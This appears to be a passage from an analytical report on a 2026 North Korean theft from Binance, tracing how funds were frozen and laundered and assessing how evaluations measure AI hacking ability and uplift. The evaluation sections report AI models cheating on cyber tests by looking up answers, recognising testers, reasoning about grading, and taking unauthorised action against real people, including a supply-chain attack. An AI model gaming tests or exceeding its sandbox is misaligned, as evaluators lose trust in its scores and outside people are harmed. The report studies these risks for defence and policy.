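| about $3 billion | 2 November | frozen coins, in round numbers | security experts, in Greig |
| $2.85 billion | 2 and 20 November | coins frozen or seized | Elliptic, in Radar Digital |
| more than $2.7 billion | 12 November | coins frozen by the US government and companies | Justice Department, in TechRadar |
| more than $1.2 billion | 12 November | the part of the $2.7 billion under US court authority | Justice Department |
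| about $32 million | by 22 November | coins that the Arbitrum council moved, still locked | the investigator SomaXBT, in Radar Digital |

*ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (Basis Desk, 2026) gives the latest figure, about $2.86 billion "recovered or frozen" on 1 December. Basis Desk publishes AI-written articles under a human editor, so it is a weaker source than the others, but its figure agrees with Elliptic's $2.85 billion. Elliptic's figure is about 44% of the $6.43 billion it thinks the thieves took, so a Justice Department official slightly overstated the share when he said his division had halted "about half" of the theft.

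These sums have not necessarily been returned to Binance. A company that freezes coins on request can also release them. A court order makes the freeze harder to undo, but the government must still complete a forfeiture and decide who receives the proceeds. SomaXBT estimated that $32 million had been recovered, about 0.5% of the loss, but those coins are still in Arbitrum's protected wallet, and Binance has not confirmed that it received them. Binance used its own money and its insurance funds to replace its customers' assets by 13 November.

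Binance also obtained a court order in Abu Dhabi on 18 November to freeze assets worth up to $6.5 billion, which its lawyers described as potentially the largest publicly known order of its kind, according to Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*. The $6.5 billion is the order's upper limit, not an amount that anyone has found. The order covers a list of about 26,000 addresses, which Binance can update, and lets Binance serve legal notice on them through the blockchain. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court also told 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen.

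The order can create legal trouble for a company that handles the coins, but it cannot make the Bitcoin network reject a transfer. Basis Desk reports that on 1 December the court gave holders of stolen funds six weeks to hand them over and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. If the six weeks run from the hearing, the deadline falls in mid-January 2027. The recovered assets will stay separate while the parties argue over who owns them.

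Subtracting the frozen coins and the $2.35 billion in known addresses from Elliptic's total leaves about $1.2 billion, but the launderers have not necessarily got away with all of it. On 2 November Elliptic had found $3.24 billion in those addresses, $890 million more than on 20 November. If Elliptic valued the coins at the prices on each date, and the whole holding fell as much as bitcoin did, lower prices would account for about $490 million of the difference. The launderers would have moved the other $400 million out of the known addresses.

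### Services that kept processing transfers

THORChain is a service for swapping coins between blockchains, run by many independent operators. Launderers used it after the thefts from Bybit, KelpDAO and Binance. Chainalysis traced more than $46 million of the Binance coins through it in the first 72 hours, and Bitquery traced about $113 million in the first week, a third of all the laundering Bitquery found. Elliptic counted another $70 million of ether that the launderers turned into bitcoin through THORChain from 17 to 20 November.

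When the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft, it asked THORChain's operators, among others, to block transactions linked to the stolen coins. Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, replied that the operators had only public data, according to 品傳媒's *川普：若證實北韓犯下幣安駭案將與北韓交涉 THORChain回應FBI封鎖呼籲* (2026), a Taiwanese news article. The article points out that this does not quite answer the request, since the FBI had already published the addresses and wanted the operators to stop the transfers, not to hand over information.

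Developers of such services have a stronger argument. They say they designed their systems so that no operator controls individual transactions. If one operator refuses a transfer, others may still process it, so asking each operator separately to refuse might achieve little. Many users also choose these services because no company or government can block them.

But the operators earn fees from the transfers, which Chainalysis estimated at more than $200,000 on the $46 million. The law professor Jiang (2026) argues in *Crypto Money Laundering* that decentralisation is a matter of degree, and that a service may be more decentralised in some respects, such as development, governance or daily operation, than in others. She thinks the main weakness of current anti-laundering law is that it relies on trusted intermediaries such as banks, so it is hard to apply to a service that claims not to be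 one.

Two cases from the Binance theft fit Jiang's view. Arbitrum is a decentralised network for most purposes, yet its council could take coins away from a thief. Nearly all of the coinjoins that Elliptic found went through a single coordinator called Kruw, which arranges the joint transactions for users of the Wasabi Wallet program. Unlike a bank, Kruw never holds anyone's coins, but a single operator chooses whom to serve. According to Reiner, Robinson said that this operator "refuses to block funds such as these".

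If Kruw started blocking the coins, the launderers would probably look for another coordinator. The replacement might be slower or have fewer users, which would give them less cover. The same applies to THORChain. Closing one route makes laundering slower and more expensive, and how much more expensive depends on how much money the next-best route can handle.

### Finding a buyer

The fees for moving coins are low. THORChain's operators earned about 0.4% of what passed through in the first three days. With a program, some patience and a few such fees, a thief can turn stolen ether into mixed bitcoin on another blockchain, but still can't pay a North Korean arms supplier's bill in ordinary money.

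TRM Labs, as reported by Crowdfund Insider, says North Korea leaves this last step mostly to a network of private dealers, underground bankers and traders that investigators call the "Chinese Laundromat". Professional launderers buy the stolen coins at a discount, then settle the debt outside the blockchain, in yuan, in goods or by paying a front company. A tracing company can follow the coins to the buyer, but the payment to North Korea does not appear on any public ledger.

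The discount compensates the buyer for the risk of losing the coins. Even a 10% discount would cost the thieves more than twenty times as much as THORChain's fees on the same coins. The discount should be larger when the coins are well known, many exchanges are watching for them, and the buyer must hold them for a long time. All three were true of the Binance coins in November.

TRM also found that these dealers prefer stablecoins, especially USDT on the Tron blockchain. Launderers swap stolen stablecoins for ether and bitcoin to keep issuers from freezing the funds, but many buyers want a currency with a steady value, so the launderers have to swap back before the sale. An issuer can then freeze the coins if it can still link them to the theft, so the launderers first spend weeks mixing and moving the funds to hide that link.

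Exchanges also serve as exits for stolen coins, sometimes unwillingly. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) traced hundreds of millions of dollars from Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company that US authorities had named a "primary money laundering concern", to customer accounts at Binance. Huione was still sending these accounts about $1 million a day in July 2025, according to ICIJ's *What is The Coin Laundry investigation?*. These sums come from Huione's business as a whole, so they don't show how much of the money was North Korean. At $1 million a day, moving the $2.35 billion that remained in the thieves' known addresses would take more than six years.

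Launderers can use many channels at once, and some dealers are probably much larger. But each extra channel adds a partner who might cheat them, talk to the police or attract attention. Neither side can sue the other, so both rely on reputation and past dealings. A state that steals a hundred times as much as before can't build a hundred times as many of these relationships in a year.

By early November, Elliptic thought the launderers had turned only an insignificant part of the Binance coins into cash. On 20 November it still saw few signs of conversion into usable money. The true amount could be higher, because Elliptic might miss sales settled in yuan or goods. But the thieves could not have sold the coins that Elliptic still saw in their addresses, unless they did so without moving them.

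### Whether TraderTraitor had already been paid

Barnhart told Greig that people who think they see North Korea moving the money are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". This is true if TraderTraitor hands over its coins as quickly as he believes, which he said is faster than any other North Korean group.

If he is right, it is the launderers who have to wait for the slow cash-out, and North Korea may have received its money in the first week. How much it received depends on whether the deal was for a lump sum or a percentage, the two arrangements Barnhart mentioned. Launderers who pay a lump sum in advance bear the whole loss when Tether or Circle freezes the coins. If North Korea instead gets a percentage of what they manage to sell, it shares that loss and has to wait for its money.

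Buying the entire Binance haul for a lump sum would have been very risky. The buyers would have lost 44% of the coins within four days, so they would have needed to pay less than 56 cents on the dollar to break even after their own costs. They would also have needed billions of dollars. It is easier to imagine launderers buying the haul in smaller parts, one after another, or working for a percentage.

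The 18,270 bitcoins that haven't moved are another reason to doubt a complete handover. The thieves could have passed on the secret keys without leaving a trace on the blockchain. But a buyer couldn't be sure they hadn't kept copies, and the obvious protection would be to move the coins to a new wallet immediately. Since nobody moved them, the simplest explanation is that TraderTraitor still had them. At the price of 20 November these coins were worth about $1.2 billion, half of everything left in the known addresses.

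Barnhart may well be right about the coins that did move. Chainalysis found some of them mixed with coins stolen earlier from the exchange Bitget, which would happen if the same launderers handled both thefts, but also if TraderTraitor did its own laundering. A seized phone or a broker's testimony would settle the question better than more tracing.

### What AI could add

AI can add little speed to the first job, because the launderers' ordinary programs were already fast enough. They could open a new wallet every 25 seconds. The launderers had at least half an hour before the first freezes, and converting stablecoins faster in that time could have saved them hundreds of millions of dollars. But a large swap needs someone to take the other side, and Vaughn's account suggests that the programs were waiting for such offers, which a model can't create.

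AI might help more with the choices that launderers make over weeks. The programs Elliptic saw repeated the same patterns, which helps investigators group wallets together. A system that responded to freezes and published blocklists could be harder to follow. Greig reported that launderers were also creating worthless tokens to break the visible link between two sets of wallets, and Elliptic had seen a similar attempt after the Bybit theft in early 2025. Launderers can already invent such methods without much help, but AI would probably let them do it faster.

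The effect should be larger for thieves who have never laundered a big sum. Marcin Zarakowski, chief executive of the recovery firm Recoveris, writes in Global Ledger's report that inexperienced criminals are increasingly using AI tools to enter cryptocurrency crime, and that they often don't know how to launder efficiently, which gives recovery teams time to act. The North Korean developer who took $62.5 million from Munchables had the same weakness. A model that explained laundering well could help thieves like these, but TraderTraitor's launderers have years of practice and don't need that help.

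AI could also help launderers get past identity checks. Exchanges that follow anti-laundering rules ask new customers for documents and often for a picture or video of their face. If AI made convincing forgeries cheap, launderers could replace accounts as quickly as exchanges closed them, and the supply of money mules would limit them less. Forgeries would help most with small sums, because exchanges can also examine the coins, and a forged identity doesn't explain where $50 million came from. Identity checks matter even less in North Korea's trade with private dealers, who presumably know who their suppliers are and buy anyway.

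AI can help least with the second job, turning the coins into money. A model can keep the accounts or translate messages between a North Korean operator and a broker, but it can't make the broker richer, more trustworthy or less afraid of prison. Better laundering might reduce the broker's discount somewhat by making the coins safer to hold. But the broker would still set the price by the remaining risk, and a theft of $6 billion raises that risk because the FBI, the stablecoin issuers and the tracing companies would all pursue the coins at once.

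This could change if AI let launderers divide a huge sum into very many small, ordinary-looking sales. The launderers of the Binance coins took a small step toward this by using tens of thousands of wallets, but the number of buyers at the end did not grow in the same way. Nothing published so far shows AI increasing the number of buyers.

### AI in tracing

Tracing is skilled and tedious work. At one minute each, an analyst would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, to read the 90,000 transactions in Elliptic's count. More than a dozen former compliance workers at large exchanges told ICIJ and the *Toronto Star* that they could hardly keep up with skilled criminals.

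Elliptic is trying to automate more of this work. It raised $120 million from Nasdaq, Deutsche Bank and other investors to build AI tools that monitor transactions and carry out investigations, according to Coin Insider's *Elliptic CEO Says AI-Driven Transactions Will Outpace Human Compliance Teams*. It already uses AI agents internally to gather intelligence and identify wallet owners. Its chief executive, Simone Maini, argues that the same kinds of tools make hacks and fraud cheaper for criminals. She has a product to sell, but wallets do need continuous checking. Elliptic warned after the Binance theft that a wallet can receive stolen coins a few hours after passing a check, so a fixed list of bad addresses goes out of date almost immediately.

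An AI agent can quickly label wallets by their behaviour, but it will sometimes be wrong, and an exchange that acts on a wrong label will freeze an innocent customer's money. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted by Global Ledger, wants exchanges to use only labels backed by evidence and to leave probabilistic guesses to investigators. That would protect customers but lose some of the time that automation saves, because somebody has to check the evidence before the coins move on.

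Better tracing helps only where someone can act on it. It could help a great deal when launderers swap mixed coins back into stablecoins or deposit them at an exchange, because the issuer or exchange can still stop the launderers if it recognises the coins within minutes. It would have made no difference to the 18,270 bitcoins, whose location everyone already knew.

John Griffin, a University of Texas researcher who studies criminal flows through large exchanges, told ICIJ that exchanges have an incentive to let criminal customers stay because they are a big source of revenue. An exchange with that incentive could buy the best tracing software and still respond slowly to its warnings.

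## What tests of AI hacking ability measure

Researchers who test an AI's hacking ability know what it did because they built the target and recorded every step, whereas investigators of a real theft can seldom tell how much AI helped. But the researchers still have to judge whether a model that broke into their practice network could also break into an exchange.

Evidence of AI hacking ability comes in five main kinds: isolated puzzles, simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish, estimates of how long a task AI can complete, trials comparing people with and without AI, and records of real misuse. Most published results come from a model working alone, so they measure the model's ability rather than uplift, which is how much it improves what a person can do. A model that is only as good as a TraderTraitor operator gives that operator no new skill, though it could do the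 work of many more operators.

### Isolated puzzles

The most common test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a small computer system with a security weakness. The model gets a goal, some tools and a limited number of tokens, and it passes if it finds the flag. The score is the share of puzzles the model solves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has about 95 narrow tasks of this kind and sorts them by the experience a person would need. In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of the tasks meant for people with one to three years in security. By 2025 they completed half, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks, which require at least ten years of experience, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in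 UK cyber evaluation*. All these scores are now out of date.

Every puzzle has a solution, so a model can keep trying until it finds one, whereas a hacker inside an exchange may be looking for a weakness that doesn't exist. Most puzzles also involve a single small system and don't penalize the model for activity that would alert defenders.

Some models find the answer without solving the puzzle. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked the records of models attempting Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online three times and its o3 model once. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability. Looking up an answer inflates the score, because there is no published solution for breaking into Binance's wallets. But if a model cheats by getting into a part of the test system that the tester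 meant to protect, it has shown some hacking skill, even though it didn't solve the puzzle as designed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built so that an attacker must take many steps in a row. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network and finishes by stealing data. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

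TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this range. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in, so a model can succeed only by finding a route they missed.

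Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

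| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | CAISI |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run | AISI |
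| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Thesis9 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100% for the model's success rate, but only on this network. A single design mistake that AISI overlooked could explain all twelve successes. To learn how often the model would beat a well-designed network, AISI would have to build several and run the model once or twice on each.

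Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it can't have been enough by itself, because that model failed on the same range. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the public versions would probably do less. The results are still impressive. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the results, the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

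AISI's Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show how the best models from Anthropic or Google would do. Most of the evidence on those models comes from system cards, in which developers describe their own models' abilities and risks. In September 2026 Anthropic called Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 its strongest released models for cyber tasks. Mythos 5.1 clearly beat Claude Opus 5 on almost every test, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test attacks on known software flaws.

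In the earlier card for Opus 5, Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, so any such skill probably came with general improvement. Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but was still well behind the specialised Mythos 5 at exploiting them, a difference that a single score for "hacking" would hide.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) goes further than AISI's results. It says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Zero Energy is at most one example of such a system.

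### How long a task can AI complete?

AISI also uses its puzzles to measure progress over time. It estimates how long an expert would need for each puzzle, having timed people on a little over a third of them and used experts' guesses for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures on short and long puzzles to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the puzzle length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This is the time a person would take, and the model may be much faster or slower.

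In February 2026 AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. A time horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year at the newer rate, compared with 2.8-fold at the older one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then done much better than the trend. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview came out a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not quite among the best models for hacking, so the comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat.

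The direction of the trend seems solid. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact level is much less certain, because only six tasks last eight hours or longer, few people have been timed on them, and the longest takes 12 hours. Once a model passes every task, the method can't measure how far its ability extends beyond them.

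AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep their scores below 100%. It says that without this cap, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons are therefore useful for comparing models but underestimate what a model can do.

An 80% success rate is also an odd standard for a thief. A thief who can easily try again may accept a tool that works one time in ten, and the same model could handle longer tasks at that rate. But before triggering a multi-billion-dollar transfer, a thief would probably want much more than 80%.

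### Models that anyone can download

Developers can't monitor how people use open-weight models, so these models matter more to North Korean operators than their rank suggests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model tested. It matched closed models released four months earlier on the puzzles and got as far as a model nearly seven months older on The Last Ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

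AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out a month after GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. One of its ten runs reached the end. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

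Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on part of the Chrome browser. It never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. This weakness matters less to thieves who get in by deceiving an employee, because they don't need a browser attack. They still have to get from the employee's computer to the systems that control the money, which is closer to what The Last Ones tests.

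If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns against such forecasts, since its estimate doesn't show whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps by closed models. Kimi K3's failure at browser attacks, three months after Mythos Preview, is a reason to think they may take longer. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have underrated them slightly.

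### People with and without AI

A randomised trial would measure uplift directly. Researchers would split people into two groups at random, give both the same hacking task, let only one group use AI, and compare how many people finish and how quickly. Such a trial could show how much North Korean IT workers could have done without Claude, which Anthropic's records on them left open.

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of this kind for hacking. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) cites CyberSecEval 3 as an example of an uplift study. CyberSecEval 3 is a set of tests from 2024 that includes people using a language model as an assistant. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience, who used a system of AI agents on capture-the-flag puzzles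 and tried to match benchmarks from a national competition.

A study of one student can show in detail how a beginner works with AI, including when they trust it too much. But it can't separate the AI's contribution from the student's own talent and effort, because nobody knows how the student would have done without AI.

Larger trials are feasible with beginners. If 20% of people finish a task without AI and 40% finish with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large university could probably recruit 160 students. Finding 160 people as skilled as TraderTraitor's operators, and getting them away from their jobs for several days, would be much harder.

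Researchers could use fewer experts by giving each one several comparable tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. Even so, trials are easiest to run with beginners, while experts carry out the largest thefts. AI could help beginners a lot and experts very little, or it could save experts a lot of time without making them more successful. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that results for one group apply to the other.

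### What real hackers ask for

Records of misuse have the advantage of involving real hackers. Google's threat analysts catalogued more than 12,000 attempts by hackers from over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted these attempts by the stage of the attack they would help with. Examples include researching a target's staff, inventing profiles for fake companies, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and finding sensitive documents in a large collection.

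The record shows what hackers wanted from AI, but seldom whether it worked. Request counts are also a poor guide to which stage of an attack AI helps with most. Hackers may send few requests about a stage because AI is useless there, because they already know how to do the work, or because they use a private model for anything sensitive. The collection includes cases of hackers using AI to gather information and write messages, much like the North Korean examples Google has published since. Rodriguez and colleagues needed another method to judge how useful such help is.

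### The DeepMind framework

That method is to identify the stages of an attack where AI lowers the cost. Rodriguez and colleagues propose pricing a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, the way a statistics office measures inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year.

The researchers begin with seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They divide each attack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. They then look for the most expensive stages, test models on the skills those stages need, and combine the results to estimate how much cheaper the whole attack has become.

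To find the expensive stages of an attack, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would cost to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware and the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign. The experts estimated how many days of work a typical Google specialist would need at each stage without AI, plus other expenses. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year.

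| Stage in the DeepMind framework | Average share of cost | Nearest stage of a cryptocurrency theft |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: studying the target | 19.2% | Choosing and reaching a target |
| Weaponization: preparing malware or other tools | 35.9% | Gaining access |
| Delivery: getting them to the victim | 8.3% | Choosing and reaching a target |
| Exploitation: using a weakness to get in | 9.8% | Gaining access |
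| Installation: making the access last | 3.2% | Gaining access |
| Command and control: directing the malware from outside | 6.4% | Gaining access |
| Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came for | 17.6% | Authorising the transfer |
| – | – | Moving the funds |
| – | – | Cashing out |

The match is rough. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues count inventing a fake company as weaponization, while in a North Korean theft it is part of reaching the target. The main difference in the table is that six of the framework's seven stages come before the thieves try to transfer any money, and none comes after. Most of what happened at Binance between when the thieves reached the wallet engineers' computers and when they emptied the wallets falls under "actions on objectives", which also covers very different acts such as switching off a power grid.

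These shares limit how much AI could save. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If it made reconnaissance free as well, the budget would pay for 2.2 times as many. The gain would be smaller for cryptocurrency thefts, because the thieves must also pay for laundering, whose cost the experts didn't estimate.

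The averages come from few cases, so one case can change them a lot. Without SolarWinds, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11.0%. None of the thirteen attacks was a theft from a bank or an exchange.

Google's labour costs are also a poor guide to North Korea's. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, which costs roughly $5,000 at a salary of $500,000 a year and $200 at the $20,000 guessed earlier for a North Korean hacker. A run that costs $50 to $100 would save Google thousands of dollars. It would save North Korea only $100 to $150, but would also free up 20 hours of a skilled person's time.

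Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck if it accounts for at least 10% of the cost. Such a stage isn't necessarily the one that most limits what the thieves earn. Waiting for a buyer who will take stolen bitcoin requires almost no labour, so it would never count as a bottleneck, but it can delay billions of dollars in proceeds.

In an early 2025 test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private puzzles, often failing because of simple typing errors in commands. That score is long out of date, but the criticism of other tests in the paper reporting this test is less dated. The paper found that researchers paid most attention to exploiting flaws and too little to reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access once inside.

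### From test scores to losses

Governments and insurers want to know how much more money thieves will steal, but no test score measures this directly. Quantitative risk models try to estimate it. Barrett, Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They start with the risk when attackers have no AI and divide each attack into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They then use scores on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to indicate how capable an AI model is, and estimate how each factor in the risk changes at that level of ability. A computer draws many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

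The crucial step is judging how much a higher test score raises a group's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group gets into ten companies a year, has a 20% chance each time of reaching the systems that control the money, and steals $50 million when it succeeds. The expected annual loss is 10 × 0.20 × $50 million, or $100 million. A new model then solves 60% of a set of puzzles, up from 30% for the previous model. Experts judge that a group using the new model would reach the money 30% of the time, so the expected loss rises to $150 million.

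The multiplication is correct, but the step from a puzzle score to a 30% chance of reaching the money is a guess, and the estimated loss depends on it. Experts who chose 22% would get a loss of $110 million, and experts who chose 60% would get $300 million. No data show who is right, because nobody has observed comparable groups attacking real exchanges with better and worse models. In the one scenario where Barrett and colleagues compared estimates from human experts and language models, some estimates of the added risk differed more than tenfold.

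Copying test scores directly into the formula would work badly. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed run, which would raise the chance of crossing a company network from zero to 100%. But North Korean hackers were already crossing such networks without these models, and even GPT-6.2 Astra would presumably fail against some networks.

Other developers face the same difficulty. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind estimated the harm that AI might add through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but called the estimates "highly uncertain" because there is little historical evidence. Losses from cryptocurrency theft are much better documented, which provides a firmer baseline, but AI's effect on those losses is nearly as hard to estimate.

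A risk model that includes only attackers will also tend to overstate the harm. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, says developers must weigh the benefits to defenders, because many of these abilities help both attackers and defenders. In the example, an exchange that used the new AI model to find and close the routes to its wallets might bring the 30% back below 20%.

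### Missing defenders and missing stages

The Last Ones has no security staff, no software that watches for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its builders also planted a route through it. Zero Energy had stronger controls and no planted route, but it still had no security team. AISI says it is adding active defences to its future tests.

This matters most for repeated attempts. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one run out of ten. If that is its true success rate, 22 runs would give it about a 90% chance of at least one success. At $85 each, AISI's figure for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, those runs would cost less than $1,900. But a real company's network isn't reset after each attempt, as the test network is. If the third attempt sets off an alarm, staff may close the way in and prevent the remaining 19.

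The tests have no defenders, but defenders aren't always present at real companies either. The Binance thieves had nine days between reaching the wallet engineers' computers and taking the money. An attack that takes a little over five hours could begin and end in one night. Leaving out defenders makes the tests too easy by an amount that varies greatly between companies and may be small where staff respond slowly.

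Models may also detect that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent called OpenClaw, confined to an isolated part of its research platform, had identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its testers will grade it. A model that recognises a test might score too low because it holds back, or too high because it takes risks it would avoid in a real system.

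Test scores also leave out supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through its supplier, because testers have to keep AI agents from acting outside the simulated network. During a routine test in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. Such attacks are one of North Korea's best methods. The Bybit thieves got in through a supplier, and a simulation that contains only the target's own network doesn't test whether a model would think of that.

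The tests are even less informative about the parts of a theft that involve deceiving people. Phishing experiments usually measure whether someone clicks on a message, which takes minutes. A realistic test of a fake recruiter would require researchers to deceive real employees for weeks without their consent. AISI has developed a way to measure how text-based models help with three complex kinds of fraud and cybercrime. This comes closer, but it measures advice to a fraudster rather than conversation with a victim.

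The puzzles, the ranges and DeepMind's seven stages all leave out laundering. Researchers could simulate the movement of coins, since software already does most of that. The cash-out would be harder to simulate, because researchers would have to assume how willing buyers are to take stolen coins. An AI could therefore score high on all these tests without changing how fast North Korea turns stolen coins into money.

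### What a state could add

For the stages they do cover, the tests may understate what North Korea could do with the same models. The simplest reason is that North Korea could spend more on each run. AISI usually stops a run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. A run with a thousand times as many tokens would cost about $85,000 at the price of Opus 4.6, a small sum for a government that has stolen billions.

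Giving a model more tokens improves its results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in computing produced roughly the same gain, with no sign of levelling off. If that continued, a thousandfold increase would produce three such gains. It might not continue, because a model can reach a step it can't do. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, and AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep following a long plan.

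North Korea's experts can also guide a model when it gets stuck, which can help a great deal, judging by the effect of hints in smart contract tests. And the thieves start with information that a model in a test usually lacks. By October, the Binance thieves had known for months what some of the wallet engineers worked on.

These advantages are largest for TraderTraitor, which needs the models least. It was robbing exchanges before any model could complete The Last Ones, so AI that can move through a company network mostly saves its operators time. The models could change more for North Korea's remote IT workers, most of whom are programmers rather than hackers. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the company's network, and a worker with a company laptop already has that access. An open-weight model that completes such an attack one time in ten is of little use to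 TraderTraitor, but it could let some of these workers attempt thefts that used to require a specialist.

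## What this means for threat models

AI developers use hacking tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, but the scores mean little without a threat model, a description of who might attack what target, by what means, and with what result.

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to break an attack into steps and state the skills, tools and money each kind of attacker needs. It then advises them to describe specific scenarios, estimate the damage, and look for the steps where AI would help most. The forum suggests starting from the worst attacks in history, and gives as examples the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya, malware that wrecked companies' computers in 2017. Someone who starts from those examples will probably think of damage to computers before they think of theft.

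### A threat model for North Korea's thieves

| | What to assume | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Money for the state, much of it for weapons | Theft brought in about a third of foreign currency in 2024, by the sanctions monitors' estimate |
| Staff | Thousands of competent programmers, but far fewer people who can complete a very large theft | TraderTraitor took about nine-tenths of the money in 2024 and most of 2025 |
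| Patience | Months of work on one target | More than four months at Binance, about six at Drift |
| Access to AI | Commercial models through accounts, and open-weight models | TraderTraitor had ChatGPT and DeepSeek accounts and used Gemini; its use of open-weight models is an assumption |
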